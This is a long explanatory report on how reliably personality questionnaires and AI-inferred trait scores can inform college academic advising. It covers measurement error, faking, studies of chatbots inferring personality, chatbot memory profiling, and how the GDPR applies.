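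A college can avoid most of the trade-off between length and reliability by asking about fewer traits. The full BFI-2 has 12 conscientiousness statements, fewer than the 15 statements in the entire extra-short form, and they measure that trait much more reliably. A college could ask about only one facet of conscientiousness, but a high alpha can be misleading. The four organisation statements reach 0.84 in Dutch, largely because they all describe tidiness. The productiveness statements have a lower alpha, 0.74, but are closer to what an adviser cares about, such as whether a student starts work on time.

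Even a very reliable score is only the student's view of himself. Among 184 students in Soto and John's study, self-ratings of conscientiousness correlated at 0.53 with a peer's rating.

### One student's margin of error

The standard error of measurement converts reliability into a margin of error for one person:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.70, the standard error is √0.30, or about 0.55 standard deviations, so a 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.07 standard deviations, each way. Owen's score of −0.8 could reflect a true level anywhere from −1.87, which is lower than 97% of students, to +0.27, which is slightly above average. At a reliability of 0.85, the standard error falls to 0.39 and his band runs from −1.56 to −0.04, so the college can be fairly sure that he is below average, but not by how much.

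Suppose the college advises students to take fewer courses if they score below the invented turning point from the workload example, a third of a standard deviation below average in conscientiousness. Owen scores below this cutoff, but his band crosses it at both reliabilities. The table shows how the cutoff affects the whole student body, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| | Reliability 0.70 | Reliability 0.85 |
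|---|---|---|
| Standard error, in standard deviations | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Owen's 95% band | −1.87 to +0.27 | −1.56 to −0.04 |
| Students who would get the opposite advice if they took the questionnaire again | 24% | 17% |
| Students whose whole band is on one side of the line | 31% | 47% |

About one student in four would get different advice if they answered the same questions on another day. If the college acted only on clear cases, it could not use most students' scores, even with the better questionnaire.

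A stricter cutoff doesn't flag the same students more consistently. If the college flagged only students at least one standard deviation below average, about 16% of all students, nearly half of those flagged would not be flagged on a retest if the questionnaire's reliability were 0.70. At 0.85, a third would not be.

Rules that combine traits classify students less consistently than rules that use one trait. Some students, like Owen, score low on both conscientiousness and neuroticism. If "low" means the bottom third, for example, and the two traits are unrelated, only 43% of these students would score low on both the next time at a reliability of 0.70, and only 58% at 0.85.

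Borchers and colleagues advise against rigid thresholds on a single trait, and the arithmetic supports this. The score can instead shift the advice gradually, so that a small error has a small effect, or the system can ask the student a question when a score is near the threshold. Averaging the scores from two sittings a few weeks apart also helps, because it raises reliability, for example from 0.70 to 0.82.

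### How long a score lasts

*Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* pooled 848 retest correlations from many questionnaires. They averaged 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.75 for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. These averages are lower than the BFI-2's figures, so a college shouldn't assume 0.85 for a questionnaire just because it is well known.

Retest correlations over a week or two mostly reflect measurement error, while those over years also reflect real change. Henry and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 for conscientiousness over 13 days, and cite an earlier study of the same questionnaire that found 0.74 over two years. At 0.74, a student who scores 0.8 standard deviations below average today would be expected to score about 0.6 below in two years, with a 95% range from 1.9 below to 0.7 above.

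Personality traits change more in younger people. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, pooled 152 longitudinal studies and compared stability over intervals of nearly seven years. The correlation between earlier and later scores rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. A high-school student's score is therefore a weak guide to that student's personality as a graduate.

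These correlations show whether people keep the same rank relative to one another, not how the average changes. Conscientiousness tends to rise through adulthood, so a college that compares a 22-year-old's current answers with norms for 18-year-olds will make him look more organised, relative to his classmates, than he is.

A university could reasonably use a score only for decisions within the same academic year, then repeat the questionnaire. Nobody has established that a year is the right limit, but answering 12 questions again takes a couple of minutes, so relying on an old score saves little. A high school, which may also need parents' permission to ask, should use a score for no more than a term and never pass it on to a college as a description of the student.

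Alpha from a single sitting can't show that a trait is stable over time, because a student in a terrible week may describe herself as disorganised in every answer. Some vendors may still offer a high alpha as proof of stability, and Borchers and colleagues list alpha among the ways to test it.

### When students know what the score is for

If Owen hears that students with low conscientiousness scores need special permission for a heavy course load, he has a reason to describe himself as organised. Two slightly more favourable answers on the 15-item form would raise his score to average. He may not think of this as lying, since most people can remember a week when they were organised.

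The best evidence on how much people inflate their scores on personality questionnaires comes from hiring. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) compared job applicants with non-applicants across 33 studies. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability. If students' scores rose by that much, a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-scoring third would identify only about 19% of them.

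The shift would be uneven, so the restrictions would fall on students who answered candidly rather than on those who guessed what the college wanted. Students can also have an incentive to score low, if a low score brings extra time with an adviser or a later deadline.

Balanced wording cancels out the answers of someone who agrees with everything, but it doesn't prevent faking. A student who wants to look organised will agree with "keeps things neat and tidy" and disagree with "tends to be lazy". Some questionnaires make people choose between two equally flattering statements, which makes faking harder but also complicates the scoring. The most dependable protection is to attach no permission or penalty to the score and to tell students so. A college that needs a rule about course overloads can base it on grades and completed credits, which students can't improve by changing their questionnaire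 answers.

### Whether a score means the same for everyone

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same level of a trait get the same score whatever group they belong to. Researchers test for it in stages. Metric invariance means that each statement is equally strongly related to the trait in every group, so a one-point difference means the same thing in each. Scalar invariance also requires that people with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average in every group, which is necessary for using a single cutoff for everyone.

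Suppose the translation of "keeps things neat and tidy" sounds stricter in one language, so its speakers rate themselves a point lower on that item than equally tidy classmates do. With Owen's comparison group, their scale score falls by about 0.1 standard deviations on a 12-item scale and nearly 0.4 on a three-item scale. Short forms therefore increase the error from a single bad translation as well as random error. An audit has to deal separately with real differences in average scores between groups.

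Evidence that the inventory works the same way across countries is mixed. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, describes a test of the older 44-item inventory in 31 countries. Metric invariance held for every trait except neuroticism, and some openness items worked less well in South and Southeast Asian and African countries. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* found invariance across age and sex among 487 undergraduates and 500 adults in Japan. This result is useful for a Japanese university but doesn't show that Japanese and American scores are interchangeable.

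Students who answer in a second language may also be less consistent. In Henry and colleagues' study, native English speakers' two sets of answers correlated at 0.69 on average, compared with 0.62 for everyone else. A college with many international students would be basing their advice on noisier scores.

Disability raises a harder problem, and most published tests compare countries, ages or sexes instead. One BFI-2 statement, "is less active than other people", counts towards low extraversion, but a student with chronic fatigue may agree with it and still enjoy socialising. Difficulty getting started on tasks is a common feature of ADHD, and the questionnaire counts it as low conscientiousness. If an advising system recommends a lighter load because of that score, it may steer a student away from courses she could manage with accommodations.

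### Type tests

Career guidance often uses questionnaires that sort people into types. The best known is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which splits people on four scales, such as introversion versus extraversion, and gives each person one of 16 four-letter types. Naviance has offered one such questionnaire, Do What You Are.

A type test puts its cutoffs near the middle of each scale, where most people score. Even with a respectable retest correlation of 0.85 on each of the four scales, a person would keep the same letter on any one scale about 82% of the time and all four letters only 46% of the time. Pittenger (1993), in *Measuring the MBTI… And Coming Up Short*, reported that as many as half of people got a different type when they retook the test, even after only five weeks.

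The underlying scales may be fairly reliable, so the main fault is in sorting people into types. A type can still be a decent way to start a conversation with a counsellor, who can ask the student whether it sounds right. An advising system should not store a student's type or use it to choose courses.

### Signs that a questionnaire is failing

A questionnaire's published reliability often doesn't carry over to a new group. *The Big Five Personality Traits as Predictors of Negative Emotional States*, a study of university students in Taiwan, found reliabilities of 0.65 to 0.80 for a questionnaire with published values of 0.79 to 0.87. In *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms*, the Chinese BFI-2 had alphas of 0.60 for extraversion and 0.62 for openness, compared with at least 0.74 for every trait in its validation study. *Psychometric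 Properties of the Arabic Big Five Inventory-2 Short Form among Undergraduates* (Alansari and Alali, 2022) found higher alphas, 0.73 to 0.79, for the 30-item form among 1,560 students at Kuwait University.

Low reliability may sometimes come from scoring errors. *Bridging eastern and western personality frameworks* reports alphas of 0.36 for openness and 0.44 for agreeableness on the Chinese BFI-2. According to the paper, the researchers reversed the scores of 24 items, but the BFI-2 has 30 that need reversing. If they left six unreversed, that alone could explain much of the problem, though the paper may simply have misreported the number. In an advising system, the same mistake could give organised students advice meant for disorganised ones.

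A college can catch most of these problems with a few checks:

- **Reliability by group.** Calculate alpha for each trait, and separately for each language and for students who registered a disability. Investigate any value below 0.70 or more than 0.10 below the published figure.
- **Scoring.** Correlate each statement with the rest of its scale. A negative correlation usually means that someone forgot to reverse an item.
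- **A local retest.** Ask at least 100 volunteers to take the questionnaire again after two weeks, and count how many would get different advice. With 110 students, a correlation of 0.83 has a 95% range of about 0.76 to 0.88, so a much smaller group would show little.
- **Careless answers.** Look for identical ratings all the way down the page. In the retest, drop students whose two sets of answers barely match, as Henry and colleagues did with seven people.
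- **Faking.** Compare this year's average with answers from a year when nothing depended on the score. A jump in conscientiousness is more likely to be a rumour about overload permissions than a sudden outbreak of tidiness.
- **Invariance.** Take students with the same total score from different groups and compare their answers to each statement. If one group consistently answers an item differently, drop the item or get a new translation.

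Asking students whether their profile sounds right is not a reliable way to check its accuracy. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, gave 33 people one profile from a questionnaire and another from conversations with a chatbot. They rated both profiles at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, although the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58.

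## Inferring traits from behaviour and conversation

Some students won't fill in a personality questionnaire, and others will slant their answers. A system can avoid both problems by estimating personality from data it already holds. It can use platform records, such as the dates on which students enrol, open readings and hand in work. A language model can also use what a student has typed to a chatbot to estimate how she would have answered the questionnaire. Either method can give the college a trait profile of every student on the system, including those who would have refused to be tested.

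### Enrolment records

In *Are You an Early Dropper or Late Shopper?*, Borchers, Xu and Pardos used about 11 million timestamped records of 150,887 Berkeley students adding courses, dropping them or joining waiting lists between 2016 and 2022. They calculated two indices for each student in each term.

The delay index shows how close to the deadline a student acts. Each action gets a score:

relative time = (date of action − start of enrolment period) / (end of period − start of period)

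Each action scores between 0, at the opening, and 1, at the deadline, and the student's index is the median of their scores. If a period lasts 20 days and Owen adds courses 2, 15 and 18 days after it opens, his scores are 0.10, 0.75 and 0.90, and his index is 0.75.

The regularity index is meant to show how evenly a student spreads the planning. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between consecutive actions, in days, divided by the length of the period. The researchers treat a higher value as more regular planning, but a standard deviation grows as the gaps become less even. In a 40-day period, a student who acts on days 1, 11, 21 and 31 has three equal gaps and an index of 0, while one who acts on days 1, 2, 3 and 31 has an index of 0.39. Either the printed formula differs from the one in the code, or the results label irregular students as regular. A college should find out which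 before using the index.

Borchers and colleagues summarise a longer study of the same records. Students who enrolled later dropped more courses after the deadline for free changes, when a drop usually costs a fee, and students with a higher regularity index dropped fewer. Late enrollers also took about 17% more courses than early ones. The last course they added was about as demanding as the first, so a shortage of easy courses doesn't explain their heavier load.

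The study also followed students from term to term. After enrolling unusually late in one term, a student tended to drop more credits late in the next, but late drops weren't followed by later enrolment. That order fits the idea that delay causes late drops, though it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a job that takes up more and more of the student's week.

An adviser can't learn much about one student from the index. The correlation between delay and late-dropped credits was only 0.09. With 629,200 student terms, that is easy to distinguish from zero, but it is too weak for an adviser to notice when meeting students.

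### Why delay is not a trait

Borchers, Xu and Pardos originally called the delay index a "procrastination index". They labelled anyone who acted later than the median time a procrastinator, which would include about half the students at any university, however well organised they were. The longer study kept the calculation but changed the name.

Borchers and colleagues now describe enrolment delay as "not itself a trait". Psychologists treat procrastination as a lasting disposition and measure it with validated questionnaires. A late enrolment in a single term may result from a work schedule, a housing problem or an advising hold, which blocks registration until the student has seen an adviser. Earlier studies found that people who enrol late score higher on procrastination questionnaires, but the link was too weak for late enrolment to serve as a measure of procrastination.

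They would accept a trait-based reading only for a pattern over several terms, with evidence that it is stable and related to outcomes. This requirement rules out one-off causes but not recurring ones. If the supermarket publishes its rota late every term, Owen will enrol late every term, and his delay will look as stable as a trait.

### Agreement with what students report

Records of how students study may reflect personality better than enrolment records do. Borchers and colleagues describe a study in which behavioural indicators of learning correlated moderately with self-reported conscientiousness and also predicted academic performance. This fits the online class described earlier, where conscientious students spread their work over the term.

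Goals are harder to infer from behaviour. Choi and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found notable mismatches between what students did on the platform and their reported goals, which were either to master the material or to do well compared with others. It isn't obvious which source to trust when they disagree. A student may sincerely want to understand organic chemistry and still cram for it because she has three exams that week.

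Much behaviour also depends on the task. In early work on tutoring software, Baker studied students who game the system, for example by clicking through hints until the answer appears. Features of the lesson explained gaming better than stable differences between students did. A proxy for personality built from behaviour in one course may therefore reflect the design of that course rather than the student's traits.

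A student who hasn't enrolled three days before the deadline needs a reminder whatever her personality, and the reminder is still appropriate if she is late because of a problem with her landlord.

### From a correlation to one student

Researchers report the accuracy of a proxy as a correlation with questionnaire scores. An adviser needs to know how often it is wrong about a student. Suppose the college splits students at the median, calling the upper half organised and the lower half disorganised, and both the proxy and the questionnaire scores follow a bell curve. If their correlation is r, the chance that a student is in the upper half on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, with the angle in radians. The chance of being in the lower half on both is the same. Adding the two gives:

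chance of a correct call = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A proxy that correlates with a trait at r = 0.3 puts a student on the correct side of the trait's median about 60% of the time (0.5 + arcsin(r)/π), compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.7 gives 75%. For comparison, the full BFI-2's retest correlation of 0.83 for conscientiousness would put 81% of students on the same side of the median both times.

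A weak proxy for a trait is unreliable even when it is used only to identify extreme cases. If the college uses a proxy that correlates with questionnaire scores at r = 0.3 to flag the least organised 16% of students, only about 29% of those flagged would be in the lowest 16% on the questionnaire. The rest would get support or a label meant for other students.

#### One student and a whole cohort

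Like rough questionnaire scores, weak proxies are more useful for large groups than for individuals. Suppose the students in one department are half a standard deviation less conscientious than those in another, and the proxy again has r = 0.3. The departments' average proxy scores would differ by about 0.15 standard deviations. With 400 students in each department, that is roughly twice the standard error, so the college would have a fair chance of detecting the difference. For a single student, the proxy narrows the margin of error by only about 5%.

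Borchers and colleagues would also allow a lower-quality proxy for studying trends across an institution, such as problems in a curriculum, but would require stronger validity before anyone uses it to assess a student.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that a whole group shares, though. If one department always publishes its timetable late, its students will enrol late and look like procrastinators, and a larger sample will only make the college more confident in that mistake. When many students in a department enrol late, it makes sense to check the timetable before inferring anything about their personalities.

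### What a chatbot can infer

How much a chatbot can infer about a user's personality depends heavily on what it asks. The clearest evidence comes from *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), in which 566 American adults each sent 15 messages to a GPT-4 chatbot and then completed the full BFI-2. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions: to work out the user's Big Five traits without revealing that aim, to get to know the user, or to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then estimated each participant's trait scores from the transcripts.

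The average correlation between inferred traits and questionnaire scores was 0.44 for the covert assessor, 0.22 for the chatbot getting acquainted and 0.12 for the plain assistant. Users found the covert assessor about as natural and pleasant as the getting-acquainted chatbot, so a student would probably not notice that an advising bot was assessing her personality. But most advising conversations resemble those with the plain assistant. A student who asks whether statistics counts towards her degree reveals little about her personality, and with a correlation of 0.12 the model would place her on the correct side of the median for a trait about 54% of the time.

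#### Real chat histories

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) used people's ordinary ChatGPT logs instead of a laboratory chat. They collected 62,090 chats from 668 people. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, training it further on chats paired with the users' questionnaire results to sort users into three groups on each trait.

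The classifiers predicted personality from chat histories better than random guessing in several cases. Desmarais reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that accuracy reached 61%. Accuracy was highest for agreeableness and emotional stability and improved with longer histories. The models performed poorly on conscientiousness, the trait that would be most useful to an advising system.

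Whether 61% accuracy is good depends on the baseline. With three equal groups, random guessing is right 33% of the time. But if 55% of people were in the middle group, always answering "middle" would be right 55% of the time, and 61% would be a small gain. Relative improvements can also mislead. Cögendez and colleagues report that accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was 33%, accuracy was 48%, not 77%, even though people were talking about themselves. With equal groups, a correlation of about 0.47 would produce the same accuracy.

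#### Interviews and guided chats

Language models have inferred personality poorly even from interviews about people's lives. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, recorded 555 American adults talking about recent emotional and social experiences, and had them complete the ten-item BFI-10 in the same session. Three models read the transcripts of the 518 people with complete data: GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, never exceeded 0.06.

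The models overestimated conscientiousness, putting nearly 300 more people in the "high" group than the questionnaire did. A college using the models to find disorganised students would miss most of those students.

Two figures in the same paper are less impressive than they look. When a related model, GPT-4o Mini, scored the transcripts three times, its conscientiousness scores had a reliability of 1.00, which shows that the model is consistent but not that it is accurate. In most conditions, the models' scores were also within one level of the true score more than 70% of the time. But on a five-point scale, a program that gives everyone a 3 is within one level of everyone who scores between 2 and 4.

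Guided conversations do better. Matšenas and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 participants, who rated their chatbot profiles as accurate. Each conversation started with a question about behaviour, such as one about something important the person had to get done that week. The chatbot's scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.58 for extraversion and 0.42 for conscientiousness, but with so few people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.42 runs from about 0.09 to 0.67. Matšenas and colleagues call the two methods statistically equivalent for three traits because the average scores didn't differ significantly. However, a sample this small can easily miss a difference, and two methods can have the same average while disagreeing about every individual.

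Wright, Ringwald and colleagues report the most favourable results in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. They had commercial models score written streams of thought and daily video diaries without training them for the task. In its press article *Say what's on your mind*, the University of Michigan presents the models as at least as accurate as a person's close family and friends. Accuracy here means agreement with what people say about themselves, and friends aren't very accurate by that standard. In Soto and John's study, peers' ratings of conscientiousness correlated with self-reports at 0.53. A model that did as well would still put about a third of students on the wrong side of the median.

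The table shows what the reported correlations mean for one student. The last column assumes bell curves and a median split.

| Study | Text | Model | Correlation | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a plain assistant | GPT-4 | 0.12 (average) | 54% |
| Peters and colleagues | Getting-acquainted chat | GPT-4 | 0.22 (average) | 57% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Life interviews | GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.25 (conscientiousness) | 58% |
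| Matšenas and colleagues | 20 guided chats | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 (conscientiousness) | 64% |
| Peters and colleagues | Covert assessment | GPT-4 | 0.44 (average) | 65% |

### Why the results differ

The type of text probably matters most. In the experiment with three chatbots, the correlation rose almost fourfold when the chatbot asked about personality, although the model, the questionnaire and the number of messages stayed the same. Correlations for public posts fall in between. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score Facebook updates and found an average correlation of 0.29.

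Training a model for the task also helps. Most of these studies gave a general-purpose model a transcript and asked for scores, which researchers call zero-shot prompting. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compared methods on a large sample of written answers and found that scores from fine-tuned models agreed most with self-reports and zero-shot scores agreed least. But fine-tuning needs questionnaire answers from hundreds of people, so a college that fine-tunes a model would still need a questionnaire.

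Zhu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step before scoring didn't make the trait scores more accurate. Giving the model more of the interview helped at first. In a test with GPT-4o Mini, most correlations were below 0.06 with 100 tokens (fragments of words), and the correlation for conscientiousness reached about 0.21 with 1,000. Using the whole interview made the errors larger again.

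Two features of the interview study may explain part of its weak results. The researchers removed punctuation, capitals and repeated words before giving the text to the models, and some of these may reflect personality. They also checked the results against a questionnaire with only two statements per trait. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.6, even a perfect measure of conscientiousness would correlate with it at only 0.77. Correcting for that raises the best correlation from 0.25 to about 0.32, which is still weak.

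All of these models are old. Even *Chatbots with personality?*, Mainz University's November 2026 announcement of a study that found chatbots can identify personality traits in texts, lists models such as ChatGPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemini 2.5. Stronger models may well do better with long histories and personal conversations, so a college shouldn't treat 0.44 as the upper limit. But a stronger model still can't infer much from a question about prerequisites, and vendors who claim higher accuracy should show it on advising conversations.

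A system also can't reliably identify which of its personality estimates are accurate. Matšenas and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-4's confidence in its estimates poorly predicted their accuracy. An advising tool that acts only when the model reports high confidence may therefore be no safer than one that acts on every estimate.

#### Errors that follow stereotypes

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, give reason to expect that inference errors will fall more heavily on some people than on others. They collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which users described their own demographics, and asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer age, gender and country from the rest.

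The model did well overall, particularly at inferring users' country, but it relied on stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men and fluent English with Americans. It misclassified half the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

The study didn't cover personality, where the evidence is more limited but more reassuring. Peters and colleagues found few differences in accuracy between demographic groups, though they call that analysis preliminary because the groups were small. Still, a model that infers gender from an interest in programming might also infer low agreeableness from the bluntness of someone writing in a second language. A college has to check for this with its own students.

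### Testing a proxy before it affects advice

Besides checking a proxy against a questionnaire, Borchers and colleagues want evidence that it stays stable over time, with the uncertainty reported. For advice to individuals, the test should go further:

1. Write down the trait, the piece of advice it would change and the lowest acceptable correlation before looking at any results. A correlation of 0.7 seems a reasonable minimum for individual advice, since even that gets one student in four wrong on a median split. None of the chatbot studies in the table comes close.
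2. Give a full-length questionnaire to at least 400 volunteers and compare. With 400 people, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% range of about 0.21 to 0.39. Volunteers are probably more organised than other students, so check that their enrolment and study records look like everyone else's.
3. Measure how well the proxy in one term predicts the proxy in the next.
4. Ask some of the students with extreme scores what was going on. If most of the late enrollers were waiting for a work rota or a student loan, the proxy is measuring money.
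5. Repeat the comparison with next year's students, and again whenever the enrolment rules or the language model change. A supplier's update can shift every inferred score overnight without any student having changed.
6. Compare the proxy with simpler options, such as responding to the behaviour itself or asking the student.

The third step may be the hardest for enrolment data. Suppose the correlation between one term's delay and the next is 0.3 (an invented figure). The formula that predicts the reliability of longer questionnaires gives a reliability of 0.63 for an average over four terms and 0.77 for an average over eight, so the college would have a decent measure of a student's habits only around the time she graduated.

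A proxy that passes all six steps is about as good as a questionnaire score. It still needs a randomised trial to show that using it improves advice.

### Traits that nobody chose to collect

A college can end up with trait-based advising by accident. Many chatbots keep notes about their users to make later conversations smoother, and these notes can build up into a personality profile that nobody requested. ChatGPT, for example, adds a note when it identifies something as likely to be useful later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 such notes in ChatGPT histories that users had obtained under European data protection law and donated to researchers.

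The chat histories came from 80 people, 65 of whom had stored notes. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), ChatGPT had created 96% of the notes without being asked, and 52% of the notes contained psychological details about the user. ChatGPT recorded some guesses as facts. For example, when one person asked for bands similar to Nirvana, it noted that the user liked Nirvana. The percentages may have changed since OpenAI introduced a new memory system in January 2026. Users can switch memory off.

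An advising chatbot could save a note from a conversation that harms a student's degree. Suppose a student writes in exam week that she can't cope, and the system saves "gets anxious under pressure". At registration it suggests four courses instead of five. The system has recorded a temporary state as a trait, although she never answered a question about neuroticism and nobody at the college decided to measure it.

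Some developers build this kind of profiling on purpose. David, Meidan and colleagues (2025), in *ProfiLLM*, designed a module that scores a user's technical skill after every message, without a questionnaire, and blends each new score into the old one:

new profile = α × latest score + (1 − α) × old profile

The weight α given to each new message shrinks as messages accumulate, so the profile stabilises. If the first message counts in full and the weight falls at the fastest rate tested, the tenth update after it counts for 25% and the fiftieth for about 6%. In the tests, a single message cut the error by 55–65%, but the users were simulated. The module measures skill, which changes with practice, and the profile becomes slower to reflect those changes as the weight shrinks. If the same method were used for anxiety, the profile of a student who had a dreadful first month would be slow to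 reflect any recovery.

Colleges can check for accidental profiling before launching a chatbot. They can list what it is able to store, limit that to academic facts such as completed courses, and turn off free-text memory. Even without stored notes, a model can respond to the tone of the current conversation. To test this, staff can write a worried and a relaxed version of the same request, attach the same transcript to both, and send each a hundred times, since a model's answers vary. A gentler tone for the worried student is appropriate. But if the chatbot also tells her more often to take fewer courses, it is basing academic advice on a trait that the college never agreed to use.

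## Establishing which laws apply

Owen's adviser won't find a law on the use of personality traits in academic advising, so she has to work out which general laws apply. She is considering three uses for his trait scores. The software could time his reminders, recommend a course load to him, or help her decide whether to approve his fifth course, which her college doesn't allow without permission. The legal consequences of these uses differ a great deal, even though the scores are the same.

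Which laws apply depends just as much on where Owen studies. Suppose first that he is in Galway, Ireland, where the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and its AI Act both apply. Most of the answers would change if he studied in Ohio or Leeds.

### Personal data and profiling

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. Owen's questionnaire answers clearly qualify, and so does a score that a model infers from his chats. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled this point in 2017 in the case of Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. It held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. A model's guess that Owen is disorganised is an assessment of him, so it is his personal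 data even if it is wrong.

Using the score is usually profiling as well. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three elements in the GDPR's definition: automated processing, personal data, and the aim of evaluating something personal about someone. The GDPR's examples of personal aspects include reliability and behaviour, which are close to conscientiousness. An adviser who adds up Owen's answers on paper isn't profiling him, but the rest of the GDPR applies once she puts the total in his file.

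The purpose of using data can matter more than the data itself. An email to every student who hasn't enrolled three days before the deadline uses only a fact about them. If the software uses the same enrolment dates to label a student a procrastinator, it is evaluating that student. The European Commission similarly distinguishes sorting people by age or height, which needn't be profiling, from drawing conclusions about them.

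The GDPR permits profiling only if the college has a legal basis, such as consent, tells Owen what it is doing, and assesses the risks in advance when they are likely to be high. If the college relies on its public task or legitimate interests instead of consent, Owen can object.

### Whether neuroticism is health data

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a college may use certain kinds of data, including health data, only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Health data are data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. The CJEU has read Article 9 broadly, so it might cover the results of a Big Five questionnaire, even though the questionnaire is not a medical record.

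In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but a reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and the Court held that this was enough to trigger the GDPR's extra protection for sensitive data. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company didn't want it. In Lindenapotheke, a 2024 case about online orders for medicines that only pharmacies can sell, it treated the orders as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

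On this reasoning, a high neuroticism score looks like health data. The BFI-2 divides neuroticism into anxiety, depression and emotional volatility, so people can draw conclusions about a student's mental health from a high score, much as they could from an order for sleeping tablets. After the Meta and pharmacy cases, the score may count as health data even if the student is well.

The opposing argument is that everyone has a neuroticism score and most people's are unremarkable. Many facts about a person, including their postcode, correlate weakly with health, and if all of them counted as health data, almost all personal data would qualify. A partner's name also reveals much more about sexual orientation than a tendency to worry reveals about illness. None of the three cases concerned a personality test, so a court could go either way.

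A college should treat neuroticism as health data anyway. If the law doesn't require this, the college has only asked for more explicit consent than it needed, but if the law does and the college treats the scores as ordinary data, it has unlawfully processed sensitive data about everyone who took the questionnaire. Owen's low score needs the same protection, because the college can't know who will score high before it asks. Conscientiousness is less sensitive unless the college uses it to look for ADHD. A chatbot's saved note that a student "gets anxious under pressure" probably needs the same protection as a neuroticism score.

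### When a recommendation becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Software that refuses a student's request for a fifth course without human involvement makes such a decision if the refusal is significant enough, but software that only gives advice the student can ignore does not.

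At most colleges, software will recommend and an adviser will sign off. The leading case on this arrangement is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

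Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) highlights another part of the ruling. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people, including Owen, even if they have never invoked it.

An adviser's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the college outside Article 22. She is making the decision if she looks at Owen's grades, asks about his shifts and sometimes overrules the software, but the software is probably making it if she has eight minutes per student and approves whatever is on the screen. Advisers rarely overruling the software is a useful warning sign but not proof, since they may have their own good reasons for agreeing with it. A better check is to have advisers write down their view of some cases before they see the recommendation, then count how often they change their minds after seeing it.

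The college also has to ask whether the effect is significant. European data protection authorities give university admission as an example of a significant decision. It is less clear whether refusing Owen one course for one term is significant, although it could delay his degree and cost him another year's rent. Choosing the date of a reminder is not a significant decision.

If Article 22 applies, the college can go ahead only if the decision is necessary for a contract with Owen, a law authorises it, or he gives explicit consent. Where the college relies on the contract or his consent, he must be able to have a person review the decision, give his view and contest it. If the decision uses health data, the contract is not enough, which is another reason to leave neuroticism out.

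Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that in the SCHUFA case, the duty fell on the agency that made the score, not only on the lender that used it. A vendor that calculates trait scores for its own purposes and supplies them to colleges could be in the same position. But most advising vendors process data on a college's instructions, in which case the college is responsible.

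#### Pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act. The AI Act amendments went ahead separately because some of that Act's deadlines were only months away (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

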